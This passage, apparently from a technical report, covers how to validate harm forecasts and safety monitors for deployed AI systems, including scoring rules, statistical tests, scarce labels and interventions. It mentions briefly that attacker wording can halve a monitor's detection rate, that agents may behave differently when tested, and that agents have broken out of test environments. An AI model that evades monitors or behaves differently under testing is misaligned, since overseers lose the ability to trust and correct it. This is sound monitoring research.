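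| Stated probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | infinite | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

An operator who judged forecasters by absolute error would be paying them to deny every risk below 50%.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* that two proper scores can still rank two wrong forecasts differently. Suppose the true chance of an onset is 2%, and one forecaster states 0.01% while another states 5%. The first has the better expected Brier score, being off by two percentage points instead of three. The second has a much better expected logarithmic score, because that score depends on ratios, and 0.01% is too low by a factor of 200 while 5% is too high by a factor of 2.5. The logarithmic score is probably the better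 guide for rare and severe harms, though its average becomes infinite if even one event occurs that was given a probability of zero.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 20% probability happen 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. It *discriminates* if it gives higher probabilities to the cases in which the event occurs. A forecaster that states the base rate every week is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. One that states 2% before every onset and 1% otherwise discriminates perfectly, but its probabilities are too poorly calibrated to use for calculating expected harm.

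The Brier score covers both. Group the $N$ forecasts by stated probability $p_k$, and let $n_k$ be the size of each group, $o_k$ the share of its forecasts that the event followed, and $\bar o$ the overall share. Then the average score is

$$\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \bar o(1-\bar o)$$

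A short record provides little evidence about calibration. If a forecaster states 13% every week for a year, we should expect about seven events, but any count from 2 to 12 is consistent with a 13% rate. If the true rate were 7%, the count would still usually fall within that range.

The AUC covers discrimination only. Plain accuracy covers neither when events are rare, and the ING study is a good example. About 2.4% of the bank's 175,000 changes caused a serious incident. Kapel and colleagues rank their models partly by "weighted recall", which averages the detection rates for harmful and harmless changes in proportion to their numbers. That works out as the share of all predictions that were correct. Never predicting an incident would score about 0.98, while the model they prefer, LightGBM, scored 0.91, or 0.93 with extra data about teams. (They also weight severe incidents more heavily.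 If the measure includes those weights, "never" scores between 0.89 and 0.93.)

The published figures allow a rough reconstruction if we assume no extra weights and an incident rate of 2.4% in the test months. Only 2% of the changes that LightGBM flagged caused an incident, so it would have caught about 6% of the harmful changes by flagging 7% of all changes, which is no better than flagging at random. XGBoost, which was ranked lower, would have caught about 20% by flagging 10%, and it had the higher AUC (0.71 against 0.67). If this reconstruction is right, ranking by that measure put the worse model first.

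### Detection, false alarms and lead time

Many operators want a warning when something needs attention, rather than a probability every day. Warnings can be scored by the share of events they catch, the number of false alarms per unit of time, and the lead time. A warning system can score very well on any one of these measures and still be poor. For example, an alarm that is always on catches every event.

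For the two-state deployment, compare a rule that warns after any alarm with one that waits for alarms on two consecutive days:

| Rule | Elevated spells detected | False warnings per 365 ordinary days | Average day of the spell on which a detection comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 87% | 18 | 2.2 |
| Two days in a row | 54% | about 1 | 5.5 |

Which rule is better depends on how much harm a missed spell does and how much work a wasted investigation takes. Counting false alarms per year instead of per forecast makes the amount of wasted work easier to see. With daily forecasts, a false alarm rate of 5% produces up to about 18 false alarms a year for each deployment.

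Both rules detect a spell only after it has begun, so they have no lead time as forecasts of onset. A careless test could still show one, because some false alarms happen to come shortly before an onset. Suppose an analyst counts an onset as predicted if an alarm went off in the preceding seven days. The alarm goes off on 5% of ordinary days, regardless of what follows, so 30% of onsets will count as predicted by chance, with an average lead time of about four days. Lead times therefore mean little without the share of onsets that random alarms of the same frequency would have predicted. An average lead time also leaves out missed onsets, so it should be reported with the detection rate.

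### The limit on skill

*Skill* is the fraction by which a forecast's Brier score is lower than that of a baseline, which here forecasts the base rate every day. In the two-state example, the base rate $\pi$ is one sixth, so the baseline's expected score is $\pi(1-\pi)$, or 0.139.

Now suppose the forecaster knows today's state with certainty. Let $x$ be 1 if today is elevated and 0 if not. The best forecast for day $h$ is

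$$p = \pi + 0.88^h\,(x-\pi)$$

Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, derives the same rule for any two-state chain, with 0.88 replaced by the sum of the two probabilities of staying put, minus 1. Since $p$ is the true probability, the expected Brier score is the average of $p(1-p)$, which equals $\pi(1-\pi)$ minus the variance of $p$. That variance is $0.88^{2h}\,\pi(1-\pi)$. Dividing by the baseline's score gives

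$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\pi(1-\pi)\,(1-0.88^{2h})}{\pi(1-\pi)} = 0.88^{2h}$$

The limit is 77% at one day, 17% at seven days and 0.05% at thirty days. No monitor can exceed it using only information about the present state.

Real forecasts fall well short of this limit. If the filter's beliefs capture half of the variance in the state, the seven-day limit halves to about 8%, and it falls further if the analyst scores the forecast against a noisy outcome. For predicting whether an alarm will go off on a given day, the limit is about 14% one day ahead and 3% seven days ahead, even for a forecaster who knows today's state.

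A claim of 20% skill at thirty days has several possible explanations. The regimes may last longer than in this example. With a factor of 0.97 instead of 0.88, the thirty-day limit is 16%. The test may have been short and the forecaster lucky, or the baseline may have been too weak. Otherwise the forecaster must be using information from outside the chain, such as a release calendar. If the release dates are fixed, this information is as useful at long horizons as at short ones, but it may improve the score only slightly. Suppose one week in four has a model update, and the chance of an onset is 29% in those weeks and 13% in the others, as in the earlier example. Knowing the calendar then gives a skill of only about 3%, even though it raises the forecast for update weeks from the base rate of 17% to 29%.

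### Four baselines

The base rate is the minimum baseline for a forecast. If the test covers several kinds of work, the second baseline is a separate base rate for each task type. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's agent runs, forecasting each category's own violation rate would have a skill of 76% over the pooled rate, without anyone reading a log. A model should get credit only for improving on those category rates.

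The third baseline is persistence, and in the two-state example it is hard to beat at short horizons:

| Horizon | Skill of persistence | Limit for any forecast from today's state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 76% | 77% |
| 7 days | −18% | 17% |
| 30 days | −96% | 0.05% |

Tomorrow's state is the same as today's on 96.7% of days. A persistence forecast, which always predicts no change, therefore gets nearly all of the available one-day skill without ever predicting a shift. A model could match its overall score and be equally useless for predicting shifts.

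Permanent states inflate a score even more. *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter*, a 2025 simulation study, followed simulated people who could enter a second regime but practically never leave it. With 25 time points for fitting, the method recognised 69% to 71% of second-regime cases in that period and 84% to 85% in the ten-point forecast period. The rate was higher in the forecast period because most of those people had already switched, and the method only had to carry their status forward.

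The remedy is to score days that start ordinary separately from days that start elevated. These are the expected Brier scores for the state on day 7 when today's state is known:

| Forecast | All days | Start ordinary | Start elevated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.139 | 0.093 | 0.366 |
| Persistence | 0.164 | 0.099 | 0.493 |
| Two-state model | 0.116 | 0.089 | 0.250 |

About 83% of the model's gain over the base rate comes from forecasting recoveries on the one day in six that starts with elevated risk. The small gain on ordinary days comes from replacing the 16.7% base rate with 9.9%, the chance of an onset on those days. The model has no skill on ordinary days compared with a constant 9.9% forecast, because every ordinary day has the same chance of an onset.

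The split has to use something the forecaster knew at the time, such as the estimated state. Henzi and Ziegel warn against selecting cases by their outcome. If an operator scores only the weeks in which an onset happened, a forecaster who always predicts an onset will score best.

Exponential smoothing of the incident rate is the fourth baseline. It has one parameter and no states, and it beat a Kalman filter on agent health scores in *ADE-PRF*.

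### The record in economics

Economists have long tested regime-switching forecasts, mostly on exchange rates and national output. In *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?*, Dacco and Satchell (1999) noted that such models usually fit past exchange rates well but forecast worse than a *random walk*, which predicts that tomorrow's rate will equal today's. They showed that this can happen even when the model is correct, because a small error rate in forecasting the next regime is enough to cancel the advantage of knowing the right model.

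Suppose a deployment averages 2 incidents on an ordinary day and 10 on an elevated one. A forecaster who picks a regime and states its average is off by an extra 8 whenever the pick is wrong. This adds $64m$ to the average squared error from random variation, where $m$ is the share of wrong picks. Always stating the long-run average of 3.3 adds $64\,\pi(1-\pi)$, or 8.9, where $\pi$ is the share of elevated days. The regime forecast therefore has the lower error only if $m$ is below 13.9%. Seven days ahead, picking the likelier regime is wrong 16.4% of the time even if today's state is certain, so the long-run average is the better forecast. If only 2% of days were elevated, the regime forecast would have the lower error only if fewer than 2% of picks were wrong.

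Weighting the two averages by their probabilities avoids this problem, because a forecast with the right probabilities can't do worse than the base rate on average. But the probabilities have to be roughly right. The interval for the daily onset rate, estimated earlier from three onsets in 150 days, went up to 0.058. If the true rate is 0.02 and the forecaster uses 0.058, the seven-day skill falls from 17% to about 1%.

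Dacco and Satchell conjectured that the problem was general, and Bessec and Bouabdallah tested this on a wide range of simulated series resembling economic growth. All of the data came from switching models, which favored the switching forecast. Even so, its average absolute error was at most 12% lower than that of a linear model without regimes, and the gain had almost disappeared by the eighth step. On average, about 60% of the error came from misjudging future regimes, 10% to 15% from parameter estimates, and almost none from uncertainty about the current regime.

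That last result may not carry over to AI monitoring. The simulated regimes were at least 2.8 standard deviations apart, so it was usually obvious which one was current. An operator whose alarm rate is 5% in one regime and 40% in the other has much less evidence about which regime the deployment is in today.

Results on real data were similar at first. Krolzig forecast US output from 1985 to 1996 and found that a linear model did slightly better overall than Hamilton's. In the 1990–91 recession, however, a version of Hamilton's model with three regimes did much better than its linear counterpart. This fits the theory that knowing the regime helps most when the current regime is the unusual one. But the result comes from a single recession, and Krolzig added the third regime after others had found that two no longer described the data after 1984.

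Boot and Pick (2014), in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, had a longer test, with 124 quarters of US output and refitting at every step. They also tried a correction. The standard forecast estimates each regime's average mostly from periods that probably belonged to it. Theirs draws on all periods, with weights that allow for doubt about which regime each one belonged to. The figures are squared errors relative to a linear model, so values below 1 favour regime switching:

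| Period | Standard switching forecast | Reweighted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–2014 | 0.999 | 0.958 |
| 1983–1993 | 0.849 | 0.763 |
| 1993–2003 | 1.091 | 1.080 |
| 2003–2014 | 1.023 | 0.988 |

The reweighted forecast was significantly better than the standard one over the full period, but not significantly better than the linear model.

The differences between decades matter more for an operator. *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015), a summary of this work, attributes much of the poor record to the choice of test period. Many tests fell in the calm decades, when the economy stayed in the middle of three regimes. The average for that regime is close to the overall average, so a model without regimes does very well. A test on an AI deployment would have the same problem. The regime model will seem to add nothing if the test year has no elevated spell, but may look very good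 if the year has a long one. The operator should fix the test period in advance, rather than pick an eventful one afterwards, and report the score for each starting state.

A regime-switching model beat the random walk at forecasting exchange rates in *The Out-of-Sample Success of Term Structure Models as Exchange Rate Predictors* (Clarida, Sarno and colleagues, 2001). The model used forward premia, the gaps between today's exchange rate and the rates traders agree on for future dates. These gave it information from outside the exchange-rate series, which the limit on skill suggests it needed, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the regimes. Guidolin and Chincoli (2017), in *Linear and Nonlinear Predictability in Investment Style Factors*, found no evidence that complex models, including switching ones, were uniformly more accurate than a naive benchmark for stock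 portfolios.

Short-horizon tests can also miss a faulty transition matrix. In simulations with three regimes, *Multi-regime Markov-switching models with time-varying transition probabilities* (2026) found that one-step errors changed by less than 1% when the fitted model had the wrong kind of transition probabilities. Transitions barely affect the next step, so an operator who cares about seven-day forecasts needs to score them at that horizon.

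### Is one forecaster really better?

Suppose the model's average Brier score is lower than the baseline's. The difference could be luck. The *Diebold–Mariano test* takes the difference $d_t$ between the two scores for each forecast, and divides the average by its standard error:

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\text{se}(\bar d)}$$

A value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The standard error has to allow for correlation between the differences. This correlation is strong when someone issues a seven-day forecast every day, because consecutive forecasts share six days. The *Giacomini–White test* addresses the more practical question of whether one forecaster is better given what is known when the forecast is issued.

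These tests need a lot of data. In the two-state example with today's state known, the seven-day model has a true skill of 17% over the base rate. Detecting that skill with 80% probability would take about 330 independent weekly forecasts, or more than six years. It would take longer with a realistic filter.

Operators won't wait six years before checking the result. If they check it every week and stop as soon as it is significant, each check adds another chance of a false positive. Henzi and Ziegel simulated this kind of stopping and found that common tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% could have an actual rate of up to 15%.

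Their alternative is an *e-value*, which works like the winnings from a series of fair bets. The operator starts with a total of 1 and bets against the claim that the baseline is at least as good as the model. Suppose the baseline gives an event a 10% chance this week and the model gives it 30%. For the Brier score, the break-even point is the midpoint, 20%. If the event happens, the operator multiplies the total by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. If not, the factor is 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. If the true chance is 20%, the average factor is 1, so the operator can expect to profit only if the model's forecast is closer to the true chance than the baseline's. The operator may check the total at any time and reject the claim once it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly.

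Allowing the test to stop early reduces its statistical power. If the model's 30% forecast is correct, the stake grows by about 2.9% a week, so it takes around 106 weeks with the two forecasts that far apart to reach 20.

Rejecting the claim shows only that the model was better than the baseline at some point in time, because this e-value tests whether the baseline is at least as good at *every* point. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) notes this limit and instead tracks the average difference in score with a *confidence sequence*, a series of ranges that all contain the true average with a chosen probability, such as 95%, however often someone checks. The method doesn't assume that conditions stay the same, so it suits deployments that change with every update. Its main version requires a bounded score, so it works with the Brier score but not directly with the logarithmic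 one.

They applied it to 25,165 baseball games, comparing the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. The odds were better on average, but the range for the difference between them took about 10,000 games to settle on that side of zero. An operator who issues one forecast a week for each of 100 deployments would need about two years to collect 10,000 forecasts. But if the deployments share a model and its faults, those forecasts would amount to far fewer independent tests.

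## Validation when labels are scarce and operators intervene

To score a forecast, an operator has to know whether the predicted event happened. Most activity in a live deployment is never reviewed, so the operator often doesn't know. Operators also act on warnings, and if the action works, the event doesn't happen and a good forecast looks wrong.

### Estimating harm from a random sample

Suppose a deployment has 20,000 unflagged sessions in a week. Reviewers read 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and find 3 violations. The estimate for all unflagged sessions is then 20 × 3 = 60 violations, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 175. As with rare onsets, the interval is wide because it is based on only 3 violations. Adding the violations that reviewers confirm among flagged sessions gives an estimate of the week's total.

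A sample with no violations is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 0.3% of sessions were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them 5% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is compatible with up to about 60 violations in the week. In the support-chatbot example at the start, the monitor missed 4 of the 20 harmful sessions. Reviewers would need to read about 10,500 of the 19,900 unflagged sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those four.

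Daily samples are a poor way to tell which state a deployment is in. If the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 sessions in the ordinary state and 5 in 10,000 in the elevated state, a sample of 1,000 sessions would contain at least one violation on 10% of ordinary days and 39% of elevated ones. The alarm in the earlier example separates the two states better, since it goes off on 5% of ordinary days and 40% of elevated ones. But a violation found in a sample is actual harm, whereas an alarm can go off when there is none.

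Reviewers can read a larger share of the suspicious sessions, as long as the operator weights the results to correct for it. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 sessions scored just below the monitor's threshold, and these contain 45 of the 60 violations. If reviewers read 500 of them and 500 of the other 18,000, each violation found in the first group counts as 4 and each one found in the second counts as 36. The standard error is then about 26 violations, compared with 34 for a simple random sample of 1,000 sessions. Most of the remaining error comes from the second group, where each violation found adds 36 to the estimate.

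Reviewers' mistakes matter more when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly judge 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions to be a violation, then on average one of the three violations they report in a sample of 1,000 sessions is a mistake. A second reviewer can check those three quickly, but not the 997 sessions that the first reviewer passed.

### When a forecast predicts the monitor

Without random review, the only recorded outcomes are those the monitor flagged, so a forecaster can score well by predicting what the monitor will flag.

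In an invented example, 20 of 100 deployments belong to security companies, whose harmless work triggers flags in 80% of weeks. The other 80 trigger flags in 10% of weeks. Real harm occurs in 5% of weeks in both groups. If the operator counts flags as the outcome, a forecaster who states 80% for the security companies and 10% for the rest has a skill of 43% over always forecasting the base rate. Against real harm, the same forecasts have a Brier score more than three times worse than that of a constant 5% forecast. A proper score doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honest probabilities of whichever outcome the operator chooses to score.

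Having reviewers check every flag isn't enough, because they still never see the violations the monitor missed. If attackers find wording that cuts the monitor's detection rate from 80% to 40%, confirmed violations halve while harm stays the same, and a forecaster who predicted that drop in confirmed violations would get an excellent score.

Monitors may be unable to detect some failures. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, labelled 24 incidents from a live system of language-model agents by whether an automated reader of the system's output could have noticed them. Three were clearly detectable and five were partly detectable. The other 16 left no trace in the text that users received, for example because a process had silently died. Testing a forecast only against that reader's verdicts would therefore cover at most a third of the incidents.

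### Many machine labels and a few true ones

One way to get more labels is to have a language model judge every session. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested such a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 labelled prompts. It caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of non-failures, whereas the paper's analysis of when to escalate had assumed 90% and 2%.

With those measured error rates, a judge that read 20,000 sessions containing 60 violations would flag about 33 of the violations and 1,037 harmless sessions. An operator who knew the error rates exactly could calculate the true count of 60 from the number of flags. But an operator who believed the false-flag rate was 5.0% instead of 5.2% would estimate 140 violations. 161 prompts are far too few to measure the rate that precisely.

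*Prediction-powered inference* avoids relying on a fixed error rate. It compares the judge with reviewers on a random sample of current sessions and subtracts the difference. Let $\ell_i$ be the reviewers' verdict on session $i$ (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) and $\tilde\ell_i$ the judge's. With $n$ reviewed sessions and $N$ unreviewed ones, the estimated violation rate is

$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{\text{unreviewed}} \tilde\ell_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{reviewed}} \left(\ell_i - \eta\,\tilde\ell_i\right)$$

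where $\eta$ sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the judge flags 11% of the unreviewed sessions. In the reviewed sample, it flags 10% and the reviewers find 6%. The judge is 4 points too high, so the estimate is 11% − 4% = 7%. On average the estimate is right however bad the judge is, provided that the reviewed sessions are a random sample.

A bad judge can still make the estimate much noisier. In the example with 60 violations, using the measured judge with $\eta = 1$ would more than quadruple the standard error compared with ignoring the judge. The best value of $\eta$ is about 0.03, which reduces the standard error by less than 1%. A judge that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged only 1 harmless session in 1,000 would reduce it by about 39%. For rare harms, machine labels do little to reduce the amount of human review needed unless false flags are also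 rare.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turned this estimate into an alarm. They built on *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which uses true labels only and allows them to arrive late. Both methods track the average error rate since monitoring began. They compute a lower bound $L_t$ on that average, an upper bound $U_0$ on the error rate before deployment, and raise the alarm when

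$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the operator will tolerate. If the true average never exceeds the limit, the chance of *ever* raising an alarm is at most a level that the operator chooses. Zhang and colleagues mostly set it at 25%, so up to one in four healthy systems could have a false alarm at some point. The guarantee makes no assumption about the quality of the machine labels, but it does need random true labels, and an operator who labels only flagged sessions loses it. It also puts no limit on how late the alarm can come.

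In the experiments, the researchers introduced the shift themselves. Each step had 1 true label and 15 unlabelled items:

| Test | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with machine labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, increasing noise | step 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Language model, harder questions from step 200 | step 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

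In the second test, machine labels reduced the delay from about 250 steps to 220, during which the model answered roughly another 3,500 questions. The delay was shorter still when a better judge, GPT-4.1, supplied the labels, with the alarm coming at step 450 on average. The outcome measured was wrong answers to exam-style questions. These are far more common than serious harm, so the gains would probably be smaller for rare violations.

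Averaging over the whole record also makes the alarm unsuitable for temporary regimes. Suppose the two-state deployment has been ordinary for 300 days, with 1 harmful session per 10,000, and the operator sets the limit at 2 per 10,000. If the rate jumps to 5, the average takes another 100 days to reach the limit, even if the operator knows every outcome. An elevated spell lasts 10 days on average, so most would end long before the alarm went off. Zhang and colleagues say they are looking for lasting degradation, and that other methods test for momentary violations.

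### Monitoring without new labels

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) tried to monitor image classifiers that keep adjusting to new data, without true labels after deployment. They used the classifier's uncertainty as a substitute for its errors. From 1,000 labelled images, they learned the uncertainty level that best separated errors from correct answers, and the share of answers that were uncertain but correct. After deployment, the monitor treats any excess of uncertain answers over that share as evidence of more errors.

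The monitor raised the alarm within 25 steps when the images became very noisy, and stayed silent when they didn't change. But its false-alarm guarantee assumes that any increase in the share of answers that are uncertain but correct is no larger than the share that are confident but wrong. Checking this requires labels from the live data, which the operator lacks. The assumption failed under heavy noise for a classifier that wasn't adjusting itself. The method never raised the alarm when Zhang and colleagues tried it on a fixed classifier. It would also be of little use for an AI agent that did harmful things with complete confidence.

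A later paper covers language models. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, had a second model score the safety of an answer or conversation as it unfolded, and raised an alarm the first time the score fell below a threshold. They set the threshold using labelled examples. If $k$ of $n$ safe examples would trigger a false alarm, the simplest version of the rule requires

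$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

With 99 conversations labelled safe and a 5% limit on false alarms, the operator picks the most sensitive threshold that flags no more than 4 of them. The false-alarm rate on new safe conversations then averages at most 5%, if they resemble the labelled ones.

This simple rule roughly matched more complex methods and tended to raise the alarm earlier. Its detection rate depended on the scoring model. It caught nearly all harmful answers in a data set the scoring model had been specially trained for, but fewer than 80% of successful attacks in conversations where people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. On maths problems, using the answering model's own word probabilities instead of a separate scorer cut detection from over 90% to about 50%, at a false-alarm rate near 30%.

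The rule applies to one conversation at a time. An operator most needs to know the risk level when the deployment changes, but the rule's guarantee may fail then because the labelled examples no longer resemble current use.

None of these methods forecasts risk. Banerjee and Raju cite the two 2026 papers in *CENTRY* as ways to detect whether risk has exceeded a threshold, and the alarm always comes after it has. A forecaster can still score last week's forecast against estimates from the prediction-powered method, and use conversation alarms as signals for a hidden Markov model.

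### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Now suppose the operator knows every outcome. A forecaster issues 20 warnings, each with a true probability of 60%, so 12 events would follow on average if no one intervened. If the operator acts on every warning and prevents 80% of the events, the average falls to 2.4. The observed rate is then 12% on average, so an accurate forecast of 60% looks five times too high.

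Intervention can also distort the measured ranking. If the forecaster gives other weeks a 20% chance of an event and the operator does not intervene, events follow 20% of the time. An analyst who compared the two groups would find fewer events after warnings than without them, and might conclude that the forecaster had ranked the weeks in reverse order of risk.

Warnings can also make a useless forecast look good. Suppose reviewers normally find half of all violations, but find all of them when a warning prompts a closer look. Then even if warnings are issued at random, weeks with warnings will have twice as many recorded violations as other weeks. A warning may lead to both prevention and closer review, and the operator can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.

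Operator intervention may have distorted the results of the ING study. Kapel and colleagues report an AUC of 0.55 for the bank's existing risk rules, barely better than chance. But approvers saw the rules' risk scores when they decided whether an IT change could go ahead, and the data cover only changes that reached production. If approvers used the scores to stop or fix the riskiest changes, the AUC understates how well the rules identified them. The new machine-learning models were trained on the same records, so they may have learned to treat some dangerous kinds of change as safe because careful review had made them safe.

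### Testing a forecast that people act on

The cleanest remedy is *silent running*, in which the system records its forecasts but hides them from anyone who could act on them. Wu did this with an automated observer that looks for made-up content in an agent system's output. It ran silently for 26 days, and the criteria for switching it on were fixed before anyone read the results. The first run produced a false alarm, and Wu fixed its cause. The observer raised no alarms in the next 12 days of live use, so Wu reported its precision as undefined rather than counting the lack of alarms as a success.

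The observer's silence was correct, but silence can also mean that a monitor isn't working. At one point during development, the observer's live mode had silently done nothing. The evidence comes from one system, tested by the person who built and runs it, and the observer detects problems that have already occurred. A forecast would face the same difficulty, though. In the two-state example, a deployment that starts in the ordinary state has a 59% chance of going 26 days without an onset. A provider with 100 independent deployments would see about 43 onsets in that time, which is enough for a useful test.

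Silent running also raises an ethical problem, because someone has to withhold warnings of harm that the operator could have prevented. In the example, 9.6 preventable events occur for every 20 warnings withheld. An independent person could receive the most serious warnings and intervene, but those cases would then drop out of the test.

*Replay in simulation* avoids most of that problem. The operator restores the situation at the time of the warning in a sandbox and runs it forward many times, with and without the action. A hundred runs without the action would estimate a 60% risk to within about 10 percentage points. The result is only as realistic as the sandbox, though. Once the agent departs from the original run, the recorded user replies no longer fit, and a simulated user has to take over. An agent may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Replay still raises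 ethical problems, because the logs contain users' data and agents have broken out of test environments before.

With *randomised response*, the operator acts on some warnings and leaves others alone, chosen at random. This tests the forecast on the cases left alone, and comparing the two groups measures how well the action works:

| Response to 20 warnings | Expected events | Warnings that test the forecast |
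|---|---|---|
| Act on all 20 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Act on 18 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Act on 10 | 7.2 | 10 |
| Act on none (silent running) | 12 | 20 |

If operators take no action on 10 warnings and 6 are followed by events, the 95% interval for the true rate is 26% to 88%, so ten cases leave the rate very uncertain. Randomising whether operators act on a warning is defensible for minor harms, such as a badly formatted report, but not for severe ones, such as leaked medical records. Results from minor harms may not carry over to severe ones.

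The last option is to *model the action*. If the action prevents 80% of events, then an observed rate of 12% implies an original risk of 0.12/0.20 = 60%. But this requires a good estimate of the action's effect. If the action prevents 60% of events, the original risk was 30%, and if it prevents 90%, the calculation gives an impossible 120%. The same 12% could also come from a 15% risk and an action that prevents only 20% of events, so the outcomes can't show whether a 60% forecast was accurate unless they include some cases in which nobody acted. This approach doesn't deliberately expose anyone to harm, but a wrong assumption about the action could leave users exposed to a risk that the operator thinks is under control.

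### When to act on a forecast

Let $C$ be the cost of acting, $L$ the loss if the event happens, and $e$ the share of events that the action prevents. Without action, the expected cost is $pL$, where $p$ is the probability of the event. With action, it is $C + p(1-e)L$. Acting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

The operator should act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. If acting costs \$1,000, the event costs \$5,000 and acting prevents 80% of events, the loss avoided is \$4,000 and the threshold is 25%.

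The cost $C$ includes lost work, which can be large. In the *Pro2Guard* tests, household robots completed few of their tasks when the monitor stopped every run that exceeded a low risk threshold. The loss avoided should also include losses on later days. In the earlier example, counting those days made tightening permissions worthwhile at a probability of only 10.5%, although the next day's saving alone never covered the cost.

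A miscalibrated forecast leads to a worse decision only if the error crosses the threshold:

| True probability | Stated probability | Decision | Expected cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | Act | None |
| 60% | 12% | Don't act | \$1,400 |
| 15% | 30% | Act | \$400 |
| 15% | 5% | Don't act | None |

The second row shows what happens if an analyst lowers the sound 60% forecast to match the 12% event rate observed after intervention. The operator stops acting, the event rate returns to 60%, the analyst raises the forecast again, and the cycle repeats.

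The exact forecast doesn't affect the operator's decision when the threshold for acting is well outside the range of plausible probabilities. With only three onsets on record, the seven-day probability in the earlier example could be anywhere from 3% to 34%. The operator would therefore act if the threshold were 1%, but doesn't know the probability well enough to decide if it were 25%. For severe harms, the threshold can be tiny. If a \$1,000 action avoids a \$1 million loss, the threshold is 0.1%, and confirming that a probability is below that takes about 3,000 forecasts without an event.

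Operators can also run a randomised test at the 25% threshold without increasing their expected loss, because acting and waiting have the same expected loss there. Users may disagree that the two options are equal, since they bear the harm from waiting while the operator avoids the losses from acting. The test also checks calibration only near the threshold.

The monitoring studies mostly leave others to decide when to intervene. Huang and colleagues score warnings by lead time, detection and false alarms, but don't make that decision. Schirmer and colleagues (2025) accept that their alarms may come too late where a late detection is much worse than a false alarm, and suggest a weaker false-alarm guarantee for those cases.

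### Forecasts tested on production data

Nobody seems to have checked a published forecast of harm from a live AI deployment against independently confirmed harm, although AI companies may have done so with unpublished forecasts.

*ADE-PRF* comes closest to forecasting a live AI system, but its production test used its own health score as the outcome. Of the score's 20 signals, 16 rely directly on data from the developer's plugin. The paper reports that before the plugin was connected, agents could deteriorate badly while outside measurements looked normal. That is a good argument for collecting better data, but because the score relies on the plugin, it could also move when the plugin changes. A test of the forecasts would need outcomes from outside the system, such as verdicts from reviewers who hadn't seen the score.

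The ING study has the better design, because its outcomes were serious incidents that staff recorded in the normal course of work. But these incidents were failures caused by IT changes at a bank, not harm from an AI system, and the forecasts were weak. Only 2% of the changes that LightGBM flagged led to an incident. Adding data about teams raised that share to only 4% and lowered the model's AUC from 0.67 to 0.60. The labels were also incomplete, because an incident counted against a change only if someone had named that change in the incident record.
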